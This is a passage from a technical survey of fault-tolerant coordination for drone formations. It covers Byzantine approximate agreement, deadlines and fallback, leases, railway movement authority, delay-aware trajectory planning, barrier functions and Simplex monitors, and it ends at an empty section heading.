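Robustness is also hard to check. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Checking every pair of groups means examining 966 pairs for seven drones and about 100 trillion for 30. They also found that in networks with random links, robustness appears at the same density of links as connectivity. This result is of little help to a designer whose drones fly in two clusters, as they do in the example.

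*Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect lying agents instead of trimming their values. Each agent sends its new value together with the values it used to calculate it. A neighbour repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the honest agents disconnect from the liar and choose new neighbours. The network of possible neighbours then needs to be only (f + 1)-robust. But Gao and colleagues assume no attack happens at the start. A drone that begins with a false altitude and then averages correctly would pass the check.

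### Agreeing on positions

Trimming each coordinate separately can put an object in an impossible position, like the truck that ended up beside its road. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy, and independently Nitin Vaidya and Vijay Garg, extended approximate agreement to positions and other vectors. In each round, an agent moves to a point in its *safe area*, the region that lies within the convex hull of every group of n − f values. This keeps the agent among the honest positions.

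The number of agents required still grows with the number of coordinates, d. It must exceed (d + 1)f with a known time limit and (d + 2)f without one. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) removes this growth by relaxing validity. Results may fall outside the smallest ball that contains all the honest inputs, as long as they stay within a fixed multiple of its radius from its centre.

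| What the drones agree on, with two liars | Drones needed, known time limit | Drones needed, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a map, safe area | 7 | 9 |
| Position and altitude, safe area | 9 | 11 |
| Position, altitude and velocity, safe area | 15 | 17 |
| Any number of coordinates, relaxed validity | 7 | 9 |

With a time limit, the multiple is √6, or about 2.45. If the honest positions fit in a ball of radius 4 m, the result may be up to 9.8 m from its centre, and any safety distance has to allow for that. Convergence is also slow, because the radius is guaranteed to shrink by only 13% a round. Getting all the drones within 0.5 m of one another could therefore take 20 rounds, or 40 m of flight. Without a time limit, the multiple rises to 6.3 and the number of rounds to 86.

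*Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Chen, Wen and Li, 2025) keeps the safe area but relaxes other conditions. To allow for disturbances, agents may end up at most a distance δ outside the span of the honest starting positions. An attacker may also block links for a limited share of the time. When a link goes silent, the receiver reuses the last value that arrived through it instead of counting the missing value as zero, so it does not mistake a blocked honest neighbour for a deceptive one.

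Each agent still needs (d + 1)f + 1 neighbours, where d is the number of dimensions and f is the number of liars. For a map position and two liars, that means seven neighbours, but each drone in the formation has only six. Reusing old values also works better for a calculation with fixed inputs than for tracking a moving helicopter.

### Different decisions in separate groups

In k-set agreement, every agent decides on some agent's starting value, and together the agents decide on at most k different values. Ordinary consensus is the case k = 1.

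*Gracefully Degrading Consensus and k-Set Agreement in Directed Dynamic Networks* (Biely, Robinson and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for networks whose links change from round to round and may work in only one direction. The algorithm does not need k, the maximum number of different values the agents may decide on, as an input. If the network stays well enough connected, all the agents decide on the same value. If it splits, each part settles on its own value, and the number of values depends on how badly the network has split.

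A *root component* is a group whose members can all reach one another but hear nothing from outside. Suppose drones 1 to 3 hear one another, and drones 4 to 7 can hear them but can't reply. Drones 1 to 3 are then the root component, and the others can adopt their decision. If drones 4 to 7 can't hear drones 1 to 3 either, there may be two root components, and neither can learn the other's decision.

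The algorithm of Biely and colleagues guarantees a single decision only if one root component keeps the same members for 4H + 2 consecutive rounds, where H is the number of rounds a message takes to get from that component to every drone. If all the links work, H is 1 and the requirement is six rounds. If the drones can only pass messages along a chain from one end, H is 6 and the requirement is 26 rounds, or 2.6 s. Biely and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a single decision if the component is stable for only H − 1 rounds.

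They suggest using k-set agreement to decide who belongs to a rescue team and to set radio schedules, since only agents that communicate regularly need the same schedule. Two separated groups of drones could safely follow different radio schedules, but could not safely make different choices about the helicopter. The algorithm assumes that messages can be lost but agents never lie.

### When enough agents cooperate

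Some tasks need a minimum number of participants but not the whole group. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. Each agent starts out either willing to act or not, and m is the number of participants the task needs. There are two conditions:

- Agreement: the number of willing honest agents that act is either zero or at least m.
- Consistency: if all the honest agents are willing, at least m of them act.

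Suppose three drones can carry a load together but two would drop it. Counting willing drones once is not enough, because the liars can tell some honest drones that they are willing and tell others that they are not. The protocol therefore repeats the count a random number of times:

1. A shared random source picks the number of rounds and keeps it secret until the last one.
2. In each round, every drone that is still active says so. It stays active only if it counts at least m + f active drones, including itself.
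3. After the last round, each active drone acts if it counts at least m.

With m = 3 and f = 2, a drone needs a count of five to stay active. If all five honest drones are willing, each always counts at least five, so they all carry the load.

If only four drones are willing, the liars can support two of them and ignore the others, so that two stay active and two drop out. In the next round the remaining pair can count at most four, so they drop out too. The attack succeeds only if the secret last round comes just when two are left. The liars then support the pair once more, and two drones try to lift the load. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30, the risk is at most 1/30, the same as for 30 rounds of Varghese and Lynch's protocol.

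The protocol avoids some failures by passing up some attempts that could have succeeded. For example, four willing drones could have carried the load, but if the liars stay silent, each of the four counts only four willing drones and withdraws.

According to Mao and colleagues, the protocol can handle up to 50% malicious agents, compared with 33% for ordinary Byzantine agreement, but the share depends on m. To guarantee cooperation despite f malicious agents, the protocol needs m + f honest ones, or m + 2f agents in total. With two malicious drones and m = 3, that is seven drones, 29% of them malicious. The share approaches 50% only when m is small compared with f.

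Mao and colleagues tested the protocol in simulated games against attackers trained to do as much harm as possible through their messages. The scores below are performance under attack as a percentage of performance without attackers. AME and ADMAC are earlier defences.

| Game | Honest agents | Attackers | Agents needed | New protocol | AME | ADMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting prey, small group | 4 | 1 | 2 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% |
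| Hunting prey, large group | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Arriving together | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| StarCraft II, four banelings | 4 | 1 | 3 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% |
| StarCraft II, three zealots | 3 | 1 | 2 | 51.5% | No result | No result |

In the last game, the enemy can shoot the agents while they wait to coordinate, which probably explains the low score. The attackers in all the games controlled only messages, so no hijacked agent could get in the others' way. The protocol also assumes that every honest agent learns at the same time which round is the last, and a bad radio link could prevent that.

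The definition doesn't cover the safety of the agents left out. In the games, an agent whose proposal fails does nothing for that step. A drone that isn't helping with the load can safely hover in its slot. But four honest drones could pass under the helicopter while the fifth hovered in their path, and this would count as success under the definition with m = 3. Partial cooperation is safe only if the designer has already checked that the agents that act and the agents that stay out won't endanger each other.

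### Values on opposite sides of a limit

Approximate agreement has a similar weakness when an action depends on a threshold. Suppose the last round leaves drone 1 with an altitude of 118.9 m and drone 2 with 119.1 m. Subtracting the 4 m error gives lower bounds of 114.9 m and 115.1 m. The two values are well within 0.5 m of each other, but under the 115 m rule, drone 1 hovers and drone 2 passes.

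More rounds make this less likely but don't rule it out. No rule can always turn nearly equal altitudes into the same action, because the drones could then average their altitudes, apply the rule, and reach the exact agreement that Fischer and colleagues proved impossible for deterministic protocols without a time limit.

Rounding doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a sensor-network example, Mao and colleagues round each sensor's reading to keep noise from causing disagreement. Readings near the middle of a rounding interval then match, but two readings on either side of a boundary still round to different values.

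The drones could add a margin and pass only if their own lower limit is at least 115.5 m. Since their values are within 0.5 m of one another, a drone that passes then knows that every honest neighbour's limit meets the original 115 m rule. But the margin only moves the boundary at which drones act differently, since a drone with a limit of 115.6 m would now pass and one with a limit of 115.4 m would not.

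Hysteresis uses one limit for switching to a choice and another for switching back, so that small fluctuations in a reading don't keep changing an agent's choice. A drone might switch from "hover" to "pass" at 116 m and switch back only below 115 m. If the helicopter climbs at 1 m/s and the drones' limits differ by 0.2 m, one drone switches 0.2 s before the other and flies 4 m in that time. If the helicopter levels off between limits of 115.9 m and 116.1 m, the drones may keep different choices indefinitely.

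A third option is to add a neutral outcome between the other two. In *crusader agreement*, which Attiya and colleagues also study, honest agents may decide "pass", "hover" or "undecided", but if one decides "pass", no other honest agent decides "hover" in the same run. Unlike exact agreement, this is possible without a time limit. It solves the problem if an undecided agent has an action that is safe whether its neighbours pass or hover. An undecided drone in the formation has no such action, because stopping may put it in the path of a neighbour that has decided to pass.

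The drones therefore need exact agreement on the action itself, and can use their altitudes to check the proposal. In Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, passing requires the support of five drones, at least three of them honest. Drone 1's own limit of 114.9 m means only that it can't rule out that the helicopter is too low. At least three honest drones can rule that out, so drone 1 can safely follow the decision.

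## Setting a deadline for agreement and falling back when it passes

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance can give the drones a common decision, but nobody knows when it will finish. The designer therefore sets a deadline, after which any drone without a decision stops and hovers.

### The last moment to wait

The designer finds the deadline by working backwards from the hazard:

longest wait = time to hazard − time to complete the fallback − margin

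Suppose the formation is 120 m from the helicopter's path at 12:00:04. At 20 m/s it will get there in 6.0 s. Each drone takes 2.5 s to brake to a hover, and the designer keeps 0.5 s in reserve for clock errors, gusts and slow software. The drones can wait 6.0 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 s, so the deadline is 12:00:07.

Each figure should be the worst plausible one. If a tailwind raised the formation's speed to 24 m/s, the drones would arrive in 5.0 s and need 3.0 s to stop at the same braking rate. The longest wait would then fall to 1.5 s.

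The protocol must finish within the 3.0 s even if the two compromised drones are the first two leaders. Suppose the first leader has 0.5 s to get a decision, and the protocol doubles that to 1.0 s for the second.

| Step | Time taken | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First compromised leader stalls until the timer runs out | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Change of leader | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Second compromised leader stalls until the timer runs out | 1.0 s | 1.7 s |
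| Change of leader | 0.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Honest leader completes the protocol | 0.3 s | 2.2 s |

This leaves 0.8 s for jamming. If the first timer were 1.0 s instead, the total would be 3.7 s, and two stalling leaders could make the formation hover every time. A timer shorter than 0.3 s would replace honest leaders before they could finish.

The deadline should be the same clock time for every drone. If each drone counted 3.0 s from when it first heard the proposal, drones that heard it late would also stop late.

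### When one drone decides and another times out

Suppose drone 3 receives its fifth commit message at 12:00:06.9 and decides to pass, but interference blocks the message that drone 4 needs. At 12:00:07 drone 4 brakes, and drone 3 may hit it. As in the coordinated-attack problem, extra acknowledgements can't rule this out.

The proposal should include the deadline, for example "pass at 12:00:10, valid only if decided by 12:00:07". Otherwise a delayed vote could complete the decision at 12:00:08, after some drones have stopped. The deadline prevents late decisions from taking effect, but drones 3 and 4 would still act differently.

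Morales-Ponce and colleagues accept that vehicles will sometimes disagree, and limit how long each disagreement can last. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The vehicles use a shared clock to divide time into equal rounds. In each round, every vehicle repeatedly broadcasts its own value and any values it has received from the others.
2. A vehicle that has a value from every member by the end of the round applies a fixed function to them, and uses the result in the next round.
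3. A vehicle that is missing any value uses a default in the next round, and broadcasts that default as its own value.
4. The function returns the default if any of the values is the default.

The drones' default could be to fly further apart. The table shows what happens if drone 4 misses one message in round 1.

| Round | What happens | Drone 4 | Other drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 4 misses drone 2's value | Close | Close |
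| 2 | Drone 4 switches to the default and announces it | Wide | Close |
| 3 | The other drones act on the announcement | Wide | Wide |
| 4 | Every drone has a full set of normal values again | Close | Close |

The drones do not need to acknowledge each other's messages. A drone that does not receive drone 4's announcement in round 2 is missing a value, so it also switches to the default in round 3.

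The one-round limit applies to each disagreement separately. If a message goes missing in every odd-numbered round, the drones will disagree in every even-numbered round, which is half the time.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicles' clocks agree to within a known limit and each message arrives within a known time or not at all. Every vehicle must know who the members are and be able to reach them all by radio, and none may send deceptive messages. The round must last at least the maximum message delay plus twice the limit on clock disagreement.

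The drones need 2 m of extra spacing to allow for a disagreement of 0.1 s. If the drone in front starts braking 0.1 s before the one behind, and both brake equally hard, the gap is 2 m shorter once they have stopped. With message delays of up to 100 ms and clocks within 5 ms of each other, the shortest permitted round is 0.11 s, so the drones actually need 2.2 m.

The other drones must still be able to use the default when they learn of the failure. If they start braking one round after the deadline, that round uses up part of the 0.5 s margin. The protocol works well for spacing, because the drones can always widen the gaps later. Passing is harder because it eventually becomes irreversible. If drone 4 misses a message just before that point and brakes, the others may find out too late to stop. The designer must therefore also ensure that a drone that stops does not block one that continues.

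### Service levels in a platoon

Morales-Ponce and colleagues apply the protocol to platooning, in which vehicles drive close together to save energy. The vehicles choose among three service levels according to how accurately they know their positions and speeds.

| Service level | What the vehicles know to within a fixed limit | Gap between vehicles | Permitted range of acceleration and braking |
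|---|---|---|---|
| High | Position and speed | Shortest | Narrowest |
| Medium | Speed only | Longer | Wider |
| Low | Neither | Longest | Widest |

At the low level, each vehicle uses its own sensors to keep its distance from the one ahead, as with ordinary adaptive cruise control. The function picks the lowest level that any vehicle reports. Mixing levels in a platoon is dangerous because a car at the low level may brake harder than the gap behind it allows for.

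In their example, three cars are driving at the medium level. The second car stops receiving messages from the third, and a little later it also loses contact with the first, just as that car brakes for a pedestrian. Without the protocol, the second car takes the first loss to mean that it is now last in line. After the second loss it falls back and brakes hard, while the third car keeps following at the medium distance. With the protocol, all three cars start widening their gaps after the first loss. This helps only if the second loss comes at least two rounds later, and Morales-Ponce and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't remove the danger when the losses are closer together.

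They tested the protocol in ns-3, a network simulator, with two to eight vehicles and 360 s of simulated driving in each experiment. The radio lost about 14% to 17% of packets, depending on the number of vehicles. Rounds of 160, 260 and 360 ms gave each vehicle time to transmit two, four or six times. With at least four vehicles and rounds of 260 ms or more, all the vehicles were at the highest level together more than 98% of the time. Larger groups did better because more vehicles relayed messages.

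Longer rounds make fallback less frequent but let each disagreement last longer. For drones flying at 20 m/s, a 160 ms round uses up 3.2 m of spacing and a 260 ms round uses up 5.2 m. The simulation used random fading of the radio signal, so the 98% figure does not measure how the protocol would perform under deliberate jamming.

### What a liar could do

A single compromised drone can keep the formation at the default by staying silent or by announcing the default every round. The drones could ignore up to two missing messages, but then two honest drones might work from different sets of values without either detecting the difference.

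A compromised drone could also cause a disagreement that never triggers the default. Suppose drone 6 reports to drones 1 to 3 that it supports the high level, and to the others that it supports only the medium level. No message is missing, so no drone reports a problem. Because the protocol does not check whether copies of a value match, the honest drones can keep flying at different levels for as long as drone 6 keeps sending conflicting reports.

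If the drones sign their values, they can use the default whenever they hold contradictory values from one sender for the same round. Drone 6 could still falsely tell everyone that it supports the high level. But because the function picks the lowest level reported, this lie can't raise the formation above the lowest level that an honest drone supports.

### Permission that expires

A lease is permission that ends at a set time, so nobody has to send a message to withdraw it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A server might give a workstation a 10 s lease on a file, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation then crashes or the link fails, the server waits until the 10 s have passed before changing the file.

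The holder has to stop relying on the lease slightly before the server considers it over. Gray and Cheriton give the usable time as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the lease's length at the server, m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the time each computer takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock differences.

Suppose drone 1 gives drone 4 a 1.0 s lease on a strip of air outside its slot. If the message takes 0.1 s including processing, and ε is 0.05 s, drone 4 can use the strip for 0.85 s. Drone 1 waits the full 1.0 s before offering the strip to drone 5. Leaving the strip empty for the last 0.05 s wastes a little time but prevents an overlap.

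A lease becomes unsafe if drone 1's clock runs too fast or drone 4's runs too slowly by more than the allowance. The opposite errors only make the lease less useful. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as there is a known limit on how fast they drift apart. Drone 4 can then count from when it requested the lease, which is always before drone 1 granted it.

Short leases free the strip sooner after a failure but need more frequent renewal. If drone 1 sends a renewal every 0.25 s, three in a row must be lost before drone 4's 0.85 s run out. With 14% of messages lost independently, that happens about 0.3% of the time. With a 10 s lease, Gray and Cheriton's file system needed 10% as much traffic to keep copies consistent as it would have without leases, and longer leases reduced the traffic little further.

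A lease for a manoeuvre must also last until the manoeuvre is complete. A drone should start to pass beneath the helicopter only if the time left on its lease covers the whole crossing, because it can't safely stop partway.

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee does not cover Byzantine faults. A compromised drone could lease the same strip to two others, or stay in a strip after its lease expired. Requiring signatures from a quorum of five drones would prevent the double lease.

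Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025) found in *LeaseGuard* that databases often implement leases incorrectly. They studied Raft, a protocol in which an elected leader keeps copies of a database consistent. Two Raft implementations had lease bugs that could make them return outdated data. Users had reported some of these bugs in 2016, and all of them were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote their paper.

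Leases can also delay recovery, because a new leader usually must wait for the old leader's lease to expire. This wait made one database unavailable for 10 s after an election. Davis and colleagues reduce the delay by letting the new leader do any work that can't conflict with the old lease. In one of their tests, the new leader could answer 99% of read requests immediately. The drones could similarly prepare their next manoeuvre while an old lease runs out, as long as they don't start it.

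### Movement authority on the railways

European railways use permissions that expire. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a movement authority allows a train to travel as far as a given point. According to the European Railway Agency's glossary entry *Section timer*, a section of track within the authority can have a timer. When the timer runs out, the section is no longer available and the authority becomes shorter.

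A separate time limit covers radio silence. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the longest a train can go without a safe message from the radio block centre, the trackside system that issues movement authorities, before it reacts. The agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists the possible reactions as an emergency stop, ordinary braking or nothing, depending on national settings. Even if the train does nothing, its existing authority still limits how far it can go. The time limit does not apply in known radio holes, where silence is normal.

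If the train brakes normally, it can release its brakes once it has stopped or received a new valid message. If it stops without receiving a new authority, the old authority shrinks to the train's current position, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to continue.

### The cost of falling back

One radio failure can make a whole network fall back at once. On 23 June 2026, Deutsche Bahn halted all trains in Germany after its GSM-R railway radio system failed. Nearly two and a half hours after first reporting the problem, the company announced that service was resuming, according to Telegraph India's *Passengers stranded after communication system failure cripples Germany's rail network* (2026). SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reports that no evidence of a cyberattack had emerged. The reports describe the operator deciding to stop the trains, not trains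 stopping automatically when their timers ran out.

When many systems fall back at once, they can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis had a rule to treat each dark junction as a four-way stop, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, describes groups of the cars standing still at junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes an investigation by Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. Waymo's remote support staff could not keep up, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

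An attacker can cause this kind of disruption. In August 2023, people in Poland misused an emergency radio signal that stops trains remotely. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that they stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend, apparently with equipment as simple as a walkie-talkie. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

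Signatures would let the drones reject false stop commands from outsiders. They don't help against jamming, because the drones fall back when messages fail to arrive. In the earlier example with two compromised leaders, just over 0.8 s of jamming is enough to make the formation miss its deadline. An attacker who repeats this can keep the drones hovering until their batteries run low. A second radio on a different frequency would make the attack harder, since the attacker would have to jam both frequencies.

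### Waiting longer or falling back

An expected-loss calculation shows whether to wait past the deadline. Suppose waiting another 0.3 s gives a 95% chance of agreement. If agreement still fails, the drones have too little room to stop properly and a 1% chance of colliding. A needless stop costs €50 in time and battery, and a collision costs €10 million.

- Waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.01 × €10 million = €5,000.
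- Falling back costs €50.

Although agreement is very likely, waiting past the deadline costs on average 100 times as much as falling back. Waiting would be cheaper only if it led to a collision less than once in 200,000 times. Before the deadline, the drones should keep waiting, because they can still stop safely and another 0.3 s might save €50.

The result can change if stopping is dangerous. If one stop in 1,000 caused a collision, falling back would cost €10,050 on average, about twice as much as waiting. In Wuhan, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road, with traffic passing on both sides.

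### Resuming cooperation

If the drones close up again as soon as one round succeeds, an unreliable link will make them keep switching between close and wide spacing, which engineers call flapping. Morales-Ponce and colleagues observed this in their simulation and suggest longer rounds to reduce it.

The drones could also fall back after one missing message but return to close spacing only after, say, 20 complete rounds in a row in which no drone announces the default. With the worst possible timing, lost messages could then make the drones disagree in one round out of 21, instead of one out of two.

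The longer wait also reduces the benefit of cooperating. If one message goes missing every 100 rounds, the basic protocol disrupts close formation for 2 of those rounds, while a 20-round wait disrupts it for 21. The designer could start with a short wait and double it after each fallback within the same minute. Every drone would have to use the same wait, so each could broadcast its count of recent fallbacks and all could set their wait from the highest count.

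After a fallback, the drones need new altitude readings and a new proposal with its own deadline before they can pass under the helicopter, because the old votes applied to an earlier time.

If a drone's radio is permanently broken, its silence keeps the others at the default until they all agree to remove that drone from the list of members. They can then return to close spacing, but they still have to keep clear of it until it has landed or left the area.

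## Keeping a safe action available at all times

A drone that has no decision by the deadline can fall back only if it still has room to stop. It can ensure this without the other drones' agreement by taking a step only if that step would still leave it a safe way to continue in every situation its information allows.

A single continuation has to be safe in every situation the reports allow. Suppose a drone can't tell whether a helicopter is about to climb or descend. Descending might be safe in one case and climbing in the other, but the drone has a safe continuation only if one action, such as stopping, is safe in both. Old reports allow more situations than new ones, so this requirement becomes harder to meet as information ages.

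### Reserving room to stop

A drone flying at speed v that brakes at rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 25 m and 2.5 s. If the drone makes a decision every 0.1 s, it flies another 2 m before it can react, so it needs 27 m of reserved air at the start of each step. To keep flying after those 2 m, it must reserve 2 m more, which moves its hover slot forward by the same distance. Otherwise, it brakes and stops at the end of the air it already has.

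At the 12:00:07 deadline, the formation is 60 m from the helicopter's path. A drone needs 25 m to stop, so a drone that starts braking at that moment stops 35 m short of the path. Once it is closer than 25 m, its only safe option is to complete the pass. Before reaching that point, it therefore needs the formation's decision and altitude limits that will stay above 115 m until it is out on the other side.

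### Recursive feasibility

A planning method is *recursively feasible* if having a safe plan now guarantees having one at the next step too. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, prove this for vehicles that share their plans with neighbours. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, there are no vehicles. Each one may join only with a plan that is safe for all later time and conflicts with no neighbour's plan.
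2. Suppose that every vehicle is following such a plan, and one of them tries to replace its own.
3. If it finds a new plan that passes the same checks, it switches, and all the plans are still compatible.
4. If it finds none, it follows the rest of its old plan, which was already safe.

Safety therefore doesn't depend on the planner finding a solution every time.

Each plan must end in a *backup set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can remain safely, such as hovering in its slot. Otherwise, a plan that avoids collisions for the next five seconds could still end with the drone at full speed in front of a wall. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that checking the plan only as far as the backup set is enough to guarantee safety for all later time.

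In Vielmetti and colleagues' method, each plan follows the vehicle's preferred route up to a switching time and then a route into the backup set. The vehicle tries the latest switching time first, then earlier ones until a plan passes. If it keeps finding a new plan before each switching time, it never has to take the route into the backup set.

The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two neighbours change plans at the same moment. If two drones each adopted a new plan before receiving the other's, both might move into the same space.

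### Robust MADER

Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, allow for messages that take up to a known time to arrive. Each drone always has a committed trajectory, which is the path it is flying, and replaces it as follows:

1. It calculates a candidate trajectory that avoids every trajectory it has received from the others.
2. It checks the candidate against any trajectories that arrived during the calculation, and starts again if there is a conflict.
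3. It publishes the candidate but keeps flying the old trajectory.
4. During a fixed "delay check", it compares the candidate with every trajectory that arrives. If it finds a conflict, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.
5. If the check ends without a conflict, it commits to the candidate and announces this.

Until that announcement arrives, the other drones must avoid both the old trajectory and the candidate, because they don't know which one the drone will fly.

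The delay check must last at least as long as the slowest message takes to arrive. Suppose messages take up to 100 ms and the check lasts 100 ms. Drone 1 publishes a candidate at time 0, and drone 2 publishes a conflicting one 60 ms later. Drone 1's candidate reaches drone 2 by 100 ms, and drone 2's check runs until 160 ms, so drone 2 discards its own candidate. Whichever drone publishes later always receives the other's candidate before its own check ends.

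Kondo and colleagues ran 100 simulations of ten drones swapping places across a circle of 10 m radius. The table shows the share of runs without a collision.

| Added message delay | Robust MADER | MADER (earlier version) | EGO-Swarm | EDG-Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 95% | 34% | 100% |
| 50 ms | 100% | 92% | 27% | 100% |
| 100 ms | 100% | 87% | 27% | 99% |
| 200 ms | 100% | 72% | 48% | 99% |
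| 300 ms | 100% | 70% | 29% | 99% |

MADER, the next best asynchronous method (one in which drones can plan at any time), achieved a reported average of 83% over the five delays. EDG-Team came within one percentage point of Robust MADER, but it switches to joint planning on a central computer when drones are close together.

The extra caution makes journeys slower. In a test with ten moving obstacles and 50 ms of delay, Robust MADER raised the collision-free rate from MADER's 99% to 100%, but the average journey took 15.81 s instead of 10.47 s.

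Kondo and colleagues also made 22 flights with two to six real drones, reaching 5.8 m/s. They detected seven potential collisions in the five flights with MADER and none in the 17 with Robust MADER. When the drones communicated directly with each other, messages took 49.8 ms on average but up to 483 ms. The delay check lasted only 50 ms, so the condition for the safety proof failed about a quarter of the time.

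A late message causes a collision only if the two plans also conflict, which may explain why nothing went wrong. In an earlier paper on the method, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022) deliberately shortened the check to cover about 75% of messages, and the simulated drones still avoided one another. These results don't show that a short check is safe, because in the example above, both drones would already have committed if drone 1's candidate took 250 ms to arrive.

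The formation can't rely on this method over a link that may lose messages or delay them without limit. A drone could instead keep its old trajectory until every neighbour whose air the candidate trajectory might enter had explicitly acknowledged it. Lost messages would then stop the drone from changing course but could not make it commit to a conflicting path.

Delay causes a different problem for planners that make agents converge on joint paths than for Robust MADER, which only needs plans that don't conflict. In *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025) found that a common method of this type weights old and current messages equally, so it treats an out-of-date plan as a real disagreement.

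### Dividing the space into cells

Drones can also avoid one another by staying in separate regions. In a Voronoi partition, each drone's cell contains every point closer to that drone than to any other. The drone plans a path that stays inside its cell, with a buffer for its own size, and ends with the drone stopped there. To do this, it needs only the other drones' positions, not their plans.

Suppose two drones are flying towards each other, 60 m apart, and each needs a 1 m buffer. Each has 29 m to the edge of its usable cell and needs 25 m to stop. Delay can make their cells overlap. If each drone uses the other's position from 0.1 s ago, it places the other 2 m too far away and its own boundary 1 m too far forward, so each needs another metre of buffer.

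According to Kondo and colleagues, the AsyncBVC method keeps drones apart with separating planes and tolerates lost messages and delays of unknown length. But old separating planes continue to restrict new plans, which can rule out many safe routes. The safety guarantee also covers only the discrete points that the planner checks along each path.

Vielmetti and colleagues confine each plan to a ball of radius R around the place where the vehicle made it. Two plans can conflict only if their starting points are less than 2R + δ apart, where δ is the required separation. The other vehicle may already have moved as far as R from its starting point, so a vehicle must be able to communicate with every vehicle within 3R + δ. If the drones used R = 27 m to leave room for stopping, and δ = 2 m, they would need a radio range of at least 83 m.

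### Control barrier functions under delay

A control barrier function h measures how far a system is from danger. It is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may choose only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large but must stop shrinking before it runs out.

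Suppose two drones must stay at least 2 m apart, so h is their gap minus 2 m, with α(h) = 0.5h. At a gap of 22 m, they may approach each other at up to 10 m/s. At 12 m, the limit is 5 m/s. If their information is 0.4 s old and they have been closing at 10 m/s, a reported gap of 22 m is really 18 m. They will then use a limit of 10 m/s when it should be 8 m/s.

In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2025) trained neural networks to provide both the barrier function and the controller. Ignoring delay made collisions much more common in their simulations. Adding a network that predicts each neighbour's current state from the age of its last message substantially reduced collisions. However, the robots tended to settle short of their goals, safety fell when they were more crowded than in training, and nobody has formally verified the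 learned barrier.

Two agents that each act on their newest data may choose incompatible actions because their information differs. In *Estimation for decentralized safety control under communication delay and measurement uncertainty*, Bresch-Pietri and Del Vecchio have two cars at a junction use older data that both share. If delays never exceed 100 ms, both cars have the full set of measurements from 100 ms ago. Each calculates every state the pair could have reached since then and looks up the permitted actions for that set. Since both get the same answer, they choose compatible actions without another message. The method requires a shared clock and a known limit on delay.

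Barrier conditions can also conflict. Avoiding one neighbour may require a robot to brake while avoiding another requires it to turn, and a car cannot turn as quickly once it has slowed down. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes each robot's preferred control with a stopping manoeuvre suited to its own brakes and steering. It uses as much of the preferred control as possible while ensuring that all the robots could still stop safely after the next step.

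In simulations with 30 robots, barrier functions alone led to a separation violation in 86% of trials. Kim and colleagues' filter had no violations in 150 trials with 10 to 30 robots. In the 30-robot trials, 85.6% of robots reached their goals with the filter, compared with 90.2% with barrier functions alone.

The robots still needed some coordination. When each one chose its own mixture, assuming its neighbours would choose the same, the combined actions failed the stopping test at least once in 26 of 50 trials. The filter avoids this by giving every robot in an interacting group the same mixture.

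### Switching to a simple controller

A designer may be able to verify a drone's braking routine but not a neural network that plans its manoeuvres. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a drone use both. A complex controller normally flies the drone, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified one before the drone reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

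The monitor has to allow for the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check. If a fault made the drone accelerate at 5 m/s² for 0.1 s, it would travel 2.0 m, reach 20.5 m/s, and then need 26.3 m to stop. The monitor should therefore switch when 28.3 m of reserved air remains, instead of 27 m.

This limits the verification work to the simple controller, the monitor and whatever they depend on. If both controllers use the same false position, the switch may come too late. An attacker who can rewrite the monitor can also disable it, so the monitor should run on separate hardware.

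### Responsibility-sensitive safety

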